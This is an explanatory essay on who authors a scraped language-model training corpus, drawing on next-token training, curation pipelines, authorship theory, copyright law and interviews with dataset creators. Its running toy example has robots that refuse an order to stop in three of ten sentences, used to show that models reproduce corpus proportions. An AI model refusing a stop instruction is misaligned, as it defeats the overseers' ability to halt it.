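# Who authors a scraped training corpus: no one, everyone or its curators

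## How a scraped corpus is made and why it acts as a specification

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Before developers turn one into an assistant such as ChatGPT, they train it on a pretraining corpus, which consists largely of pages copied from the web. A current corpus can contain more than twenty trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The people who wrote those pages were reviewing restaurants, answering homework questions and arguing about politics. Hardly any of them meant to describe how a machine should behave, but their writing partly determines how the model behaves. In that sense the corpus is an unauthored specification, a text that determines how a system behaves although nobody composed it as a statement of how the system should behave. Whether "unauthored" is the right word depends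 on what counts as authorship, how people assemble the corpus and what training does with it.

### Next-token training

The training task is simple. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, describe it as predicting the next word from the words before it. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the answer. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) so as to make that token slightly more probable. Over a corpus of N tokens, the quantity to minimise is the average

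L = −(1/N) Σₖ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

where xₖ is the k-th token and p is the probability that the model gave it in the light of the preceding ones. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to this loss. A token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The formula has no term for truth or for good conduct.

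Suppose the whole corpus consists of ten sentences. All ten begin "When they told the robot to stop, it", seven end with "obeyed", and three end with "refused". Only the last word is uncertain. If the model gives "obeyed" the probability q, and "refused" the rest, its average loss on that word is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so the loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A model that gave obedience and refusal equal probability would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave obedience a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.76. If a model gave obedience a probability of 1, its loss would be infinite at the first refusal. The best-fitting model therefore reproduces the corpus's proportions, even if the developer would have preferred a robot that always stops.

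The same holds for corpora of any size, given a sufficiently flexible model. According to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), the loss is lowest when the probability the model assigns to each token after a given string equals the share of times that token followed the string in the training data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes minimising this loss as equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data.

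Proportions of this kind can reflect more than grammar. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts word pairs in queries that people put to a restaurant-finding system in Berkeley. "Chinese" followed "want" six times, and "english" followed it once. A model fitted to those queries will predict more requests for Chinese food than for English food, even though nobody wrote a rule that diners in Berkeley prefer it.

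Real models are more complicated than the ten-sentence example. Most long strings never recur, and Jurafsky and Martin note that even the entire web is too small to yield good counts for whole sentences. A neural network must therefore extrapolate from similar passages, and no one specifies what counts as similar. The proportions also show up in the output only if the operator samples words according to their probabilities. As Serrano and colleagues explain, an operator can instead take the most probable word every time. The robot in the example would then obey in ten cases out of ten, and the three sentences about refusal would have no visible effect on the output.

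### One forum post, from writer to model

Suppose someone on a forum asks why people say sorry when they have done nothing wrong, and a stranger writes a good answer, hoping to help or perhaps to be admired. Readers vote on the answer, the site ranks it by those votes, and moderators may delete it. Other people link to the thread, and crawlers (programs that copy web pages) can find it by following those links.

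Votes can directly determine whether a post enters a corpus. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, includes Reddit posts but excludes comments shorter than 500 characters, comments with fewer than three votes, and anything that moderators had removed. More often, a post arrives as part of a general crawl. The usual source is Common Crawl, an archive that holds around 250 billion pages and gains three to five billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024).

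Developers seldom publish the next steps in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for one of its open models in *Olmo 3* (2025). The institute began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 releases of Common Crawl. It extracted the readable text from each page and discarded the code. It then removed pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or were in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion documents. The answer about apologies passes these filters if it is in English and reasonably long.

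The institute then deleted exact copies, which cut the pool to 12.8 billion documents, and near-copies, which cut it to 9.8 billion. It kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster of near-copies, so if another site had republished the thread, it might have kept that page instead of the original. Finally, it removed long passages that recurred across the pool, which left 9.7 billion documents.

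At this point a quality filter scored each document. The filter is a small classifier that the institute trained partly on answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The institute borrowed the idea from an earlier filter, DCLM-fastText. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) recounts that the designers of that earlier filter chose the forum's top answers by karma, Reddit's tally of votes. Reddit users who voted on those answers thus had a small influence on which web pages the institute's filter later rated as good writing.

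The score then determined how often the document appeared in training. In one illustration, the institute discards the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of a topic and repeats the highest-scoring 5 per cent seven times. About one in eighty of the initial web documents, or 3.15 billion, contributed at least one token to the training run. If the answer about apologies is among them, each of its tokens slightly changes the model's parameters every time it is repeated.

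A stranger's forum post may even reappear in a different form. For a later and shorter stage of training, the institute had another language model rewrite Reddit threads on academic subjects as multiple-choice questions, which the original posters would probably not recognise. These questions made up 5.9 per cent of that stage's text.

### The corpus as a weighted mixture

A corpus usually combines several collections of this kind: web pages, computer code, academic papers, encyclopedias. One can write it as

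D = Σ wᵢ Dᵢ

where each Dᵢ is a source, each wᵢ is the share of training text that comes from it, and the weights add up to one. The formula helps to separate the people involved. Contributors write the documents inside each Dᵢ. Platforms and institutions influence what contributors write and how much of it anyone sees. Curators, who design the crawl, the filters and the mixture, decide which documents enter Dᵢ and then choose the mixture weights wᵢ (how they choose is a subject in itself). For a single document, as Albalak and colleagues observe, the two decisions differ only in range: a filter multiplies it by zero or one, while mixing can multiply it by any whole number.

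In the toy corpus, suppose the seven obedient robots come from instruction manuals and the three refusals from novels. If the developer weights the manuals at 0.7 and the novels at 0.3, the model gives "obeyed" a probability of 0.7. If the developer weights the two sources equally, the probability falls to 0.5, although nobody has written or deleted a sentence.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a recent set of real weights for a pretraining run of 23.8 trillion tokens. The first column below follows from the report's token counts.

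| Source | Share of distinct text | Share of training text | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 40.2% | 35.0% | 1.51 |
| Code | 26.6% | 35.5% | 2.32 |
| Science and technology | 19.6% | 23.9% | 2.11 |
| Multilingual web | 12.2% | 5.0% | 0.71 |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.65% | 0.77 |

The company's choice of weights cut the multilingual web to well under half its natural share and raised code by a third. Outsiders rarely see such figures. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases against the criteria of a published transparency index. Developers had adequately disclosed the size of the corpus for 37 releases, its composition by subject area for only three, and its composition by language for only two.

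### Data in place of rules

Engineers usually build a machine from a specification, a document that details which inputs should produce which outputs. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts names alphabetically. Somebody has to decide how to handle the apostrophe in "O'Donnell", and a programmer then writes that decision into the code as a rule.

In 2017 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy argued in an essay, *Software 2.0*, that neural networks had changed this arrangement. Nobody writes the rules of a neural network by hand. The programmer collects examples, and training searches for a program that fits them. Karpathy's analogy was with compilation, the step that turns source code into something a computer can run: the source code was now largely "the dataset that defines the desirable behavior", and training compiled it into the finished network. To correct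 a fault, one added examples of the cases that had gone wrong. (By 2025, as Marton Trencseni reports in *Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy had added a third era, in which the source code is a prompt in plain English.)

Training data acts as a specification in a causal sense, because changing the data changes what the program does, as changing the rules used to. Two developers who train the same architecture on different data get different programs, and anyone who wants the toy model to refuse less often can edit the ten sentences.

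But Karpathy was writing mainly about labelled datasets, in which a person has paired each input with the desired output. In MNIST, a classic collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, each image is labelled with the correct digit. A scraped sentence has no such label and is evidence only that somebody wrote it. Some lists on the web put O'Donnell before Oakley and others put it after, with nothing to show which order is correct.

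A specification also gives people a standard for calling something a fault. If a program misplaces O'Donnell, its engineer can point to the clause it violates. When the toy model refuses three times in ten, it matches the corpus perfectly, so anyone who objects has to appeal to a standard outside the corpus.

Filters supply part of the missing standard. A developer who repeats some pages seven times and discards others expresses a preference about which text to train on, but that preference leaves most questions of conduct open. GenLaw, a project on generative AI and the law, notes in its explainer on training data that the makers of MNIST had one definite purpose, while the makers of a general-purpose model want it to do so many things that "good" data is badly under-specified. The makers of a general-purpose model also cannot inspect every example. Karpathy warned in 2017 that networks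 can silently adopt the biases in their data, which means that a developer can specify something without knowing it.

### Base models, post-training and dispositions

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. It may well answer a question with a list of further questions, because questions on the web often come in lists. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers show it demonstrations of good answers, collect preferences between answers, and reward successful attempts at tasks. This can be a large undertaking. In the main campaign of this kind for Beam, Reflection AI generated more than 100 million trial runs over four weeks.

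In post-training, developers specify what they want, which can shift a model's outputs away from the proportions in the corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that base models are often well calibrated, so that claims they give a 70 per cent probability are true about 70 per cent of the time. Models may lose this calibration after post-training. No set of demonstrations covers every situation, and where post-training gives little guidance, a model may fall back on its pretraining prior, the range of behaviour it learned from pretraining text.

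The training stages are not always separate. The Allen Institute mixed instruction examples into the later part of Olmo 3's base training. The French company PleIAs went further in *It's All Training* (2026) and merged all the stages into one, using synthetic text that it generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Such a model has no separate base version and was not trained on forum posts. Large general-purpose models are not yet trained this way, so the distinction remains useful for them.

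A disposition is a model's stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many prompts. One refusal by the toy model shows very little, but if a model refuses about three times in ten across hundreds of differently worded orders to stop, that is a disposition. A disposition is inherited if it comes from the pretraining corpus and no one deliberately trained it in. Researchers need experiments to establish which dispositions are inherited.

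As to who authored the corpus from which a model inherits them, there are four answers to consider:

- No one authored it, because nobody composed the whole.
- Everyone who wrote for the web authored it together.
- Its authors are the platforms and institutions that shaped what people wrote and what others saw.
- Its authors are the curators who designed the crawlers, filters and mixtures.

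## What makes someone an author, tested on works with many hands

These four answers may not contradict one another, because "author" has several meanings. The word can refer to someone who did any one of four things, and each gives a condition that one can apply to a corpus:

- A person meets the condition of wording if they composed the sentences, as opposed to copying or choosing them.
- A person meets the condition of design if they intended the text as a whole to have a certain character, and that intention explains why it has it.
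- A person meets the condition of arrangement if they chose which parts to include, and in what order or proportion, without following a rule that left them no choice.
- A person meets the condition of answerability if others may reasonably ask them to explain, correct or withdraw the text.

In the toy corpus about robots, the writers of the manuals and novels supply the wording, and the developer who weights the two sources supplies the arrangement. Design is harder to find, because it requires someone who wanted three in ten of the robots in the corpus to refuse and picked the sentences to get that result. On answerability, a reader can fairly ask a novelist why her robot refuses, but it would be odd to ask her why the model does.

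Mag Uidhir (2010), in *Minimal authorship (of sorts)*, argues that authorship connects a person, a work and a description of the work, such as "poem" or "film". On this view, someone is an author of a work as a film only if they are directly responsible, at least in part, for its being the film it is, which requires that their intentions shaped it in more than a trivial or accidental way. The stranger who answered the question about apologies is the author of a forum answer, but that doesn't settle whether she is also an author of the corpus as a corpus.

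Mag Uidhir illustrates the difference with *Warhol Flowers*, a 1964 print that Elaine Sturtevant made from a silk screen Andy Warhol had used for his *Flowers* series. Her work has a Warhol print as a part, but Mag Uidhir denies that Warhol is one of its authors, since only Sturtevant's intentions made it the work it is. If contributors to a corpus are in Warhol's position, they are not its authors either. But the comparison assumes that somebody is in Sturtevant's position, with an intention that covers the whole corpus.

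### Whose voice, and whose name

The French critic Roland Barthes challenges even the condition of wording in *The Death of the Author* (1967). He takes a sentence from a Balzac story about a castrato disguised as a woman. It describes Woman's sudden fears and irrational whims, and Barthes asks whose opinion this is. It might be the hero's, Balzac's own or a piece of received wisdom, and Barthes says nobody can ever know. He argues that a text is "a tissue of citations" from countless places in the culture, and that a writer can only combine kinds of writing that already exist. The reader holds the citations together and gives the text whatever unity it has.

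Barthes's point about citations is almost literally true of a web corpus, but his point about the reader fits less well. His model reader is the spectator at a Greek tragedy, who hears both meanings of a word when each character hears only one. No person takes in a whole corpus that way. Only a training program processes all of it, and it does so to reduce a loss.

His argument also leaves the condition of wording more or less intact. Even if Balzac borrowed every idea in the sentence, he still put those words in that order, and a scholar who found the same sentence in an earlier book would conclude that he had copied it. Barthes denies only that knowing who composed a sentence settles what it means. In a reply also titled *The Death of the Author*, the American writer William Gass objected that Barthes, in announcing the author's death, was really calling for it. If so, Barthes was recommending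 a way to read, which cannot change who wrote what. But he does bring wording and arrangement closer together, because if all writing is combination, a novelist and an anthologist differ mainly in the size of the pieces they combine.

Michel Foucault (1969), in *What is an Author?*, asked instead what people use authors for. He observed that a private letter has a signatory and an anonymous poster on a wall has a writer, but neither has an author. An author's name groups texts together and affects how people receive them. Discovering that Shakespeare was not born in the house that tourists visit would not change how his name works, but discovering that he did not write the sonnets would. By this standard most of the web, including the answer about apologies, has writers but no authors.

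On Foucault's account, institutions assign authors to texts, and they began doing so partly to punish people. Books acquired real authors, rather than mythical or sacred ones, once someone could be punished for writing them. Strict copyright rules came later, around the turn of the nineteenth century. The kinds of text that needed a named author also changed. Medieval readers accepted a medical claim only if it carried a name such as Hippocrates, but they enjoyed stories without asking who had made them up. By the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, readers accepted scientific texts on their merits and had begun to want to know who wrote a poem. A text can therefore gain or lose someone to answer for it without any change in its wording.

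Foucault also recalls how Saint Jerome decided whether several texts had the same author. Jerome excluded any text that was worse than the others, contradicted their doctrine, differed from them in style or mentioned events after the author's death. A web corpus fails Jerome's tests of quality, doctrine and style. Quality filters reduce the differences in quality, but none of the filtering steps the Allen Institute described for Olmo 3 checks whether one page agrees with another.

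### When contributors become coauthors

A work made by many people can still have a design if they share one, and philosophers disagree about how much they need to share. In *We Did It*, Bacharach and Tollefsen (2010) find some accounts of multiple authorship too permissive because those accounts count mere contributors as authors. They instead require coauthors to have made a joint commitment, an idea they borrow from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert.

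According to Trogdon (2024), in *Complete Artworks without Authors*, people are jointly committed to making a film "as a body" when they are committed to acting together as though a single agent were making it. None of them needs a private intention to make the whole film. But according to Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, people who act together owe certain things to one another, and each needs the others' agreement to leave early. If two friends are writing a guidebook and one stops after the third chapter, the other has grounds for complaint. Someone who deletes her answer from a forum may disappoint the other people in the thread, but she has broken no agreement with them.

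As Trogdon points out, Bacharach and Tollefsen offer joint commitment only as a necessary condition of collaborative authorship. It can therefore be used to exclude people as authors, but not to establish by itself that anyone is one.

The 1967 James Bond spoof *Casino Royale* shows what can happen without it. The film had seven directors and twelve screenwriters, and was shot at three British studios. The directors were told not to communicate with one another. Almost nobody except the producer, Charles Feldman, saw a complete script, and one of the directors later had to invent scenes to connect the episodes. Feldman said afterwards that he had lost control. Trogdon argues that such a film may have no author, because the directors may have intended only to shoot their own scenes and fulfil their contracts, and Feldman was not ultimately responsible for the film on his own.

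Trogdon argues that Feldman did not become an author by starting the project, hiring everyone and dividing up the work. If he had, producers would routinely count as part-authors of their films, which they do not. This argument is only as strong as the intuition about producers, which seems to come from films whose director did have the whole work in mind.

Trogdon is less certain about American comics of the 1940s, which some studios made on an assembly line. A writer supplied the idea, a penciller drew the pages, an inker went over them, a letterer added the speech and a colourist chose the colours. On Bacharach and Tollefsen's approach, authorship depends on an intention to make the work by some substantive procedure, meaning one that goes beyond the minimum anyone must do to make a comic. The head of a studio set up the assembly line and presumably intended to make comics with it. Until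 someone explains what makes a procedure substantive, Trogdon finds it hard to say whether that makes him the author of a comic he barely looked at. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether someone who designs a pipeline of crawlers and filters is the author of the resulting corpus.

### Compilations in American and European law

US copyright law can treat arranging other people's material as authorship. Section 101 of the statute, as published on govinfo, defines a compilation as a work made by collecting existing materials or data and selecting, coordinating or arranging them so that the whole is "an original work of authorship". The definition includes collective works such as anthologies and encyclopedias, whose parts are works in their own right.

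The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist, which published directories for larger areas, asked to license Rural's listings and used them anyway when Rural refused. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copyists. Rural sued and won in the lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court.

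The U.S. Supreme Court divided the statutory definition of a compilation into three requirements. Someone must collect existing material, must select, coordinate or arrange it, and must by doing so create something original. Originality requires only that the compiler make these choices without copying another compiler's and with some minimal creativity.

Rural fell short even of that. It listed the name, town and number of everyone who applied for a telephone. That was the most obvious selection, and it may not have been Rural's at all, since the state required the company to publish a directory. Rural put the names in alphabetical order itself, but the Court called that order "practically inevitable". The Court also rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which some lower courts had rewarded compilers simply for the labour of collecting.

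A compiler who passes the test gets what the Court called "thin" protection. It covers the selection and arrangement but not the parts, so a rival can use the same facts in a different arrangement. Under this rule, a corpus's curator could claim the decision to include the thread about apologies and to repeat it, but not any sentence in the thread.

Choosing can count as authorship even when the chooser adds no words. In 2025 a trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled on headnotes, the short statements of legal points that the publisher Thomson Reuters attaches to court opinions. The ABA Journal reports that he held even a headnote copied verbatim from an opinion can be original, because the editor chose what to keep, much as a sculptor chooses what to cut from a block of marble. At the appeal hearing, the judges largely avoided originality and concentrated on whether an AI company's use of the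 headnotes was fair, according to MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*. The sculptor comparison seems to fit curators in that they discard far more than they keep, but they could not look at every page in a crawl the way a sculptor looks at the marble.

European law does reward the labour of collecting, though not as authorship. The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC* (1996) grants copyright in a database if its selection or arrangement is the author's own intellectual creation, which is close to the American rule. It adds a separate right for the database's "maker", the person who takes the initiative and the risk of investing in it. The investment can be money, or time and effort, spent obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. Subcontractors do not count as makers. A maker can stop others from extracting all or a substantial part of the database,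 but gains no new right in the works it contains.

The "sweat of the brow" doctrine treated paying for a collection as a way of authoring it. The EU's Database Directive also rewards that investment but doesn't treat it as authorship, so a company that spent years checking an alphabetical directory might hold the maker's right in Europe without being an author.

### Five hard cases

A telephone directory consists mostly of facts. Subscribers supply their names, the company, Rural, assigns the numbers, and in the U.S. Supreme Court's view neither originates in an act of authorship. Rural still meant to produce a directory, so it modestly meets the condition of design, and subscribers knew whom to call about a mistake. Rural also did all the arranging, but that work doesn't meet the condition of arrangement.

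Authorship is easier to divide in an anthology. The poets wrote the poems, and the editor planned the book and chose what went into it. A reader can therefore take complaints about a poem to its poet and complaints about omissions to the editor.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Collective Works* lists anthologies and online encyclopedias as examples of the same legal category, but Wikipedia is much harder to divide up by contributor than an anthology. Several people may rewrite a sentence until nobody can sensibly say whose it is. The copyright scholars Bently and Biron note that most legal systems judge joint authorship by the relationship between the participants, the level and kind of their participation, and how far their contributions merge. On Wikipedia the contributions merge thoroughly, but the relationships vary a great deal. A regular editor who follows the project's policies and defends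 changes on its discussion pages looks like a party to a joint commitment, unlike someone who corrects a comma and never returns.

Simone (2014) reports in *Copyright and Collective Authorship*, a thesis on Wikipedia, film, Indigenous art and large scientific projects, that many scholars think copyright law handles such collaborations badly. Readers nevertheless cite "Wikipedia" as they might cite an author. In *The Romantic Collective Author*, Margaret Chon traces the social processes that gave the site this standing as a collective genius and authority. Foucault would have recognised this use of a name to guide how readers treat a text without identifying who wrote it. Readers can usually correct the errors they find, which is useful but doesn't make anyone answerable for them.

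Nobody wrote the English language. Individuals coined some of its words and editors arrange its words in dictionaries, but the language took shape without a plan, as what economists call a spontaneous order. Barthes, following the poet Mallarmé, writes that "it is language which speaks, not the author". This does not make English an author under any of the four conditions, because a language has no intentions and nobody can ask it to withdraw a word.

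Suppose a librarian writes a policy of buying every book by a local writer and every novel that wins one of ten prizes, and her staff follow it for thirty years. She intended a certain kind of collection, but she has not read most of the books and could not have predicted which ones would arrive.

The librarian resembles the artist Sol LeWitt, who wrote instructions for wall drawings that assistants and sometimes untrained volunteers carried out. Mag Uidhir regards LeWitt as the sole author of the drawings. The librarian's claim is weaker because prize juries make many of the choices for her. If the law instead required her to take one copy of every book published in the country, she would have no more claim to the selection than Rural had. In either case, a reader can ask her why the library holds a certain book but has to ask the writer about what it says.

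| Work | Wording | Design | Arrangement | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone directory | Hardly anyone: mostly facts | The company, partly on the state's orders | No one, though the company did the work | The company |
| Anthology | The contributors | The editor | The editor | Contributors for their pieces, the editor for the choice |
| Wikipedia | Its editors, often inseparably | Committed editors, in outline | Many editors, piecemeal | Each editor for their edits; unclear for the whole |
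| Natural language | Speakers who coined words, mostly unknown | No one | No one | No one for the language; speakers for what they say |
| Library with an acquisitions policy | The writers of the books | The policy's author, in outline | The policy's author, where the policy leaves real choices | The librarian for the holdings, writers for the contents |
| Scraped training corpus | Open | Open | Open | Open |

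### Causing a text, authoring it and answering for its effects

Someone who writes a pamphlet, prints it and hands it out causes the text to exist, authors it and bears responsibility for its effects. When more people are involved, these roles can belong to different people.

A person can cause a work without authoring it. In 1995 the painter Chuck Close made a silk-screen self-portrait in eighty colours with three printers from the studio Brand X. The printing was enormously demanding, and the print would not have existed without the printers. Mag Uidhir still counts Close as the only author, because he decided on the image, the colours and the scale, and the printers acted only to carry out his intentions. On this view, no amount of work makes a producer an author. The Supreme Court concluded much the same about Rural.

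A person can also be the author of something without being responsible for its effect. Nobody told Frankie Laine, who sang the theme song for Mel Brooks's film *Blazing Saddles* (1974), that the film was a comedy. He took it for a serious western and sang with complete sincerity, which made the film funnier. The performance was Laine's own, but the joke was the film-makers', because they knew where they would put the song.

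Responsibility can likewise fall on someone who neither wrote the text nor authored its arrangement. Suppose a contractor types one wrong digit into a telephone directory, and people trying to reach a hospital get a private house instead. The telephone company did not type the digit, and by the reasoning in *Feist* it authored nothing in its white pages. But it published the directory, so people who relied on the number can fairly expect the company to correct it and explain what went wrong.

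## The case that no one authored the corpus

A scraped corpus might belong beside natural language in the table, because many people supplied the words but nobody designed the whole or is responsible for it. This view draws on the old idea that people can produce something orderly together without planning it.

### Human action without human design

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson gave the idea its best-known wording in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), where he wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs, for example, did not realise that he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson also distrusted stories about founders such as Lycurgus of Sparta. He suspected that these founders had led people who already wanted the institutions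 attributed to them, and that later generations credited the founders with a plan because it is simplest to imagine an author behind every work.

In 1967 the economist Friedrich Hayek took the title of an essay from Ferguson's phrase, and a Spanish journal reprinted the essay as *Los resultados de la acción del hombre* (2016). Hayek traced a long-standing confusion to the ancient Greeks, who divided everything into the natural and the artificial. "Artificial" can mean that people brought a thing about or that they planned it. English is artificial in the first sense but not the second, and Hayek wanted a middle category for such things.

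He thought that much of the law belonged there. He rejected the view that every legal rule expresses a legislator's will, because people lived by shared rules of justice long before anyone legislated, and legislators still depend on rules that nobody has fully written down. If he was right, rules can govern conduct without anyone having laid them down, and the idea of a specification without an author is not contradictory.

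A corpus resembles a language in some respects. Many scattered people contribute to it for their own purposes, and patterns appear that none of them intended. For example, diners in Berkeley requested Chinese food more often than English food, though no diner decided that this should be the pattern.

But Hayek explained in *Kinds of Order in Society* (reprinted 1981) that the members of a spontaneous order continually adjust to one another. A shopkeeper who charges too much loses customers and lowers the price, and a speaker who uses a word oddly gets a puzzled look. People on the web adjust to one another too, but their adjustments stop affecting a corpus once the crawler has copied their pages. If one list puts O'Donnell before Oakley and another puts it after, both lists can remain in the corpus indefinitely.

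diZerega (2025), in *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science*, uses a narrower definition that excludes even language. On this account, the participants in a spontaneous order follow explicit rules and receive a standard signal of success, such as a price in a market or an experimental result in science. A forum with a running tally of votes arguably comes closer to this than English does. A corpus sends its contributors no signal at all, and most of them never learn that they are in it.

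A more serious difficulty is that a corpus has coordinators. In *Spontaneous Order*, a paper for a free-market think tank, Sternberg (2025) defines a spontaneous order by its lack of a coordinator. She discusses the critic Paul Cantor's suggestion that nineteenth-century serialised novels were spontaneous orders, because readers reacted to each instalment and novelists responded. Sternberg agrees that the readers' reactions were spontaneous but denies that the novels were, because the reactions made a difference only if whoever wrote the next chapters took them into account.

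Votes on the forum answer about apologies work similarly. Readers cast them for their own reasons, and they affect a corpus only because a curator chose to filter by votes. Sternberg adds that wherever someone has designated an authoritative version of a text, there is a constructing mind, and a developer who trains on a corpus has to settle on a version. She does regard the genre of the novel as a spontaneous order. The web is more like that genre, while a corpus is more like a single novel.

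In *About this Issue*, a 2009 Cato Unbound debate, the lawyer Timothy Sandefur argues that any order looks constructed from close up and spontaneous from far enough away. The U.S. Constitution, for example, was a written plan but also an episode in the long growth of English common law. The legal scholar John Hasnas replies that a constructed order has a designated final decision-maker and a spontaneous order has none. By his test, the web is spontaneous and the corpus is constructed, because a developer can decide what its model will train on but nobody can decide what the web will contain. Anyone who thinks that no one authored the corpus therefore needs an argument that works even when there is a final decision-maker.

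### The argument from intention

Such an argument can start from what the people involved intended:

1. A specification has an author only if someone intends its content as a specification.
2. The people who wrote for the web intended other things.
3. The curators have not read what they compiled, so they cannot have intended its content.
4. Nobody chose the dispositions that models acquire from it.
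5. So the corpus has no author.

The opening premise has some support from the philosophy of artifacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artifacts gives the example of a tailor who makes a coat and leaves scraps of cloth, but intends to produce only the coat. An earlier version of the entry, drawing on the philosopher Risto Hilpinen, restricts authorship to intended products, which makes the tailor the author of the coat but not of the scraps.

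A corpus is not a scrap, though, because its curators meant to make the corpus. Only its role as a specification could be a by-product. The argument therefore shows at most that nobody authored the corpus as a specification, and someone may still have authored it as a collection of text.

Even for specifications, the premise may be too strong. Suppose a clerk keeps a diary of how she does her job. After she leaves, her manager gives the diary to her successor and tells him to do everything the way it describes. The clerk wasn't giving instructions when she wrote it, and the manager, who made it into instructions, never read past the first page. Nobody intended the content as a specification, yet it would be strange to say that the new clerk's instructions came from no one.

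A defender of the argument can answer that the instructions have a writer and an adopter but no author. That position is coherent, but it makes "no author" a fairly weak claim, since one person still wrote the whole text and another put it into force. Developers are in the manager's position. They have known at least since Karpathy's 2017 essay that a network's training data determines much of what written rules used to determine.

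The premise that web writers were not writing for a model is mostly true. The stranger who explained why people apologise meant to say something about conduct, but she was addressing human beings. The premise is false for text produced for training, such as the instruction examples that the Allen Institute mixed into Olmo 3's base training. As a developer adds more of this material to the scraped pages, the argument covers a smaller share of the corpus.

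### Eighteen interviews with dataset creators

The claims about curators need evidence about what curators know and do. For *The social construction of datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 people who had made datasets for machine learning. They held the interviews by teleconference between July and September 2022, and a typical one lasted about an hour. They began with the most cited datasets and found participants through personal contacts and referrals. The interviews covered these datasets:

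| Kind of data | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Crawled web text | Common Crawl, C4 |
| Images gathered from the web | LAION-5B, YFCC100M |
| Reviews and ratings | Amazon Reviews, MovieLens |
| Tests of language ability | SQuAD 2.0, GLUE, SuperGLUE, WiC, TweetEval, WinoGrad, WinoGrande |
| Video, vision and emotion | UCF101, IKEA Assembly, Taskonomy, WorldStrat, IEMOCAP |

Orr and Crawford found four themes: scale, resources, shortcuts and accountability.

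Many participants treated size as a goal in itself. The creator of Amazon Reviews had started by asking how big a dataset of its kind could be, and several others thought that quantity would outweigh bad material. Size also kept them from examining their data. One of the creators of C4, a corpus that Google researchers filtered from Common Crawl, said that at some point a dataset "becomes too large to audit", especially by hand. Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl said that he and his colleagues focused on improving the next crawl rather than reviewing old ones.

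Money, computing power and staff were all scarce. The makers of IKEA Assembly wanted a balance of men and women, but they accepted a dataset with too many men because they were short of time and did not want to discard what they had already collected. Nagel was the only person with the technical skills to collect and prepare Common Crawl's releases, and he kept to tasks that he could finish quickly.

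Creators saved effort by relying on other people's judgement. C4's team used a public list of obscene words unchanged, to avoid imposing its own beliefs about what was bad. One of TweetEval's creators said the team had not checked its reused datasets for bias, because most had already appeared in academic publications. The creator of two language tests took high citation counts as a sign that other researchers had vetted a dataset.

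It was often unclear who was in charge. Google's researchers built C4 to train a language model called T5. One of them recalled that nine people created T5 and that "none of us was the dataset person", meaning that nobody had taken responsibility for the data and tried to make it as good as possible.

Participants commonly passed accountability to lawyers. Google's legal department let the C4 team publish only instructions for rebuilding the dataset from public sources, not the dataset itself. A creator of YFCC100M likewise described having little freedom. Others passed accountability to users. Nagel said users had to decide what the law allowed them to do with Common Crawl, and that there was no practical way to enforce its terms of use.

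Orr and Crawford say that their sample is not representative. Two-thirds of the interviews were with people in the United States, and most participants worked at universities or nonprofit organisations. Company employees were generally reluctant to take part, although companies train most of the largest models. Of the datasets covered, only Common Crawl and C4 are general collections of web text. The interviews also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when much less money depended on such collections. People describing the flaws of their own work also have some reason to stress how little choice they had.

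### What the curators knew and chose

The interviews support the premise that curators have not read what they compiled, and arithmetic makes it almost certain. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than a hundred thousand years to read twenty trillion tokens.

But people can intend the general character of something without knowing its parts, as the librarian with the acquisitions policy did. Hayek made a similar point about crystals. Nobody could build one by placing each molecule, but a chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal will form, and so control some of its general features. A curator who repeats the highest-scoring pages seven times has the same limited kind of control. The premise therefore shows that no curator intended most of the sentences in the corpus, but someone may still have intended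 it to be mainly English or to contain a great deal of code.

Whether the premise that nobody chose the resulting dispositions holds depends on which dispositions one means. A stable tendency to answer questions correctly is a disposition, and developers certainly want it. Jenia Jitsev, one of the creators of LAION-5B, told Orr and Crawford that a larger dataset forces a system to develop new capabilities. A creator of C4 reasoned that removing text about sex probably would not hurt the model, because most standard tests do not mention sex. Both were thinking about how data would affect a model's behaviour, even if only on tests.

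Restricting the premise to inherited dispositions makes it true by definition, because a disposition counts as inherited only if no one deliberately trained it in. That leaves open how many of a model's dispositions are inherited, which has to be discovered rather than assumed.

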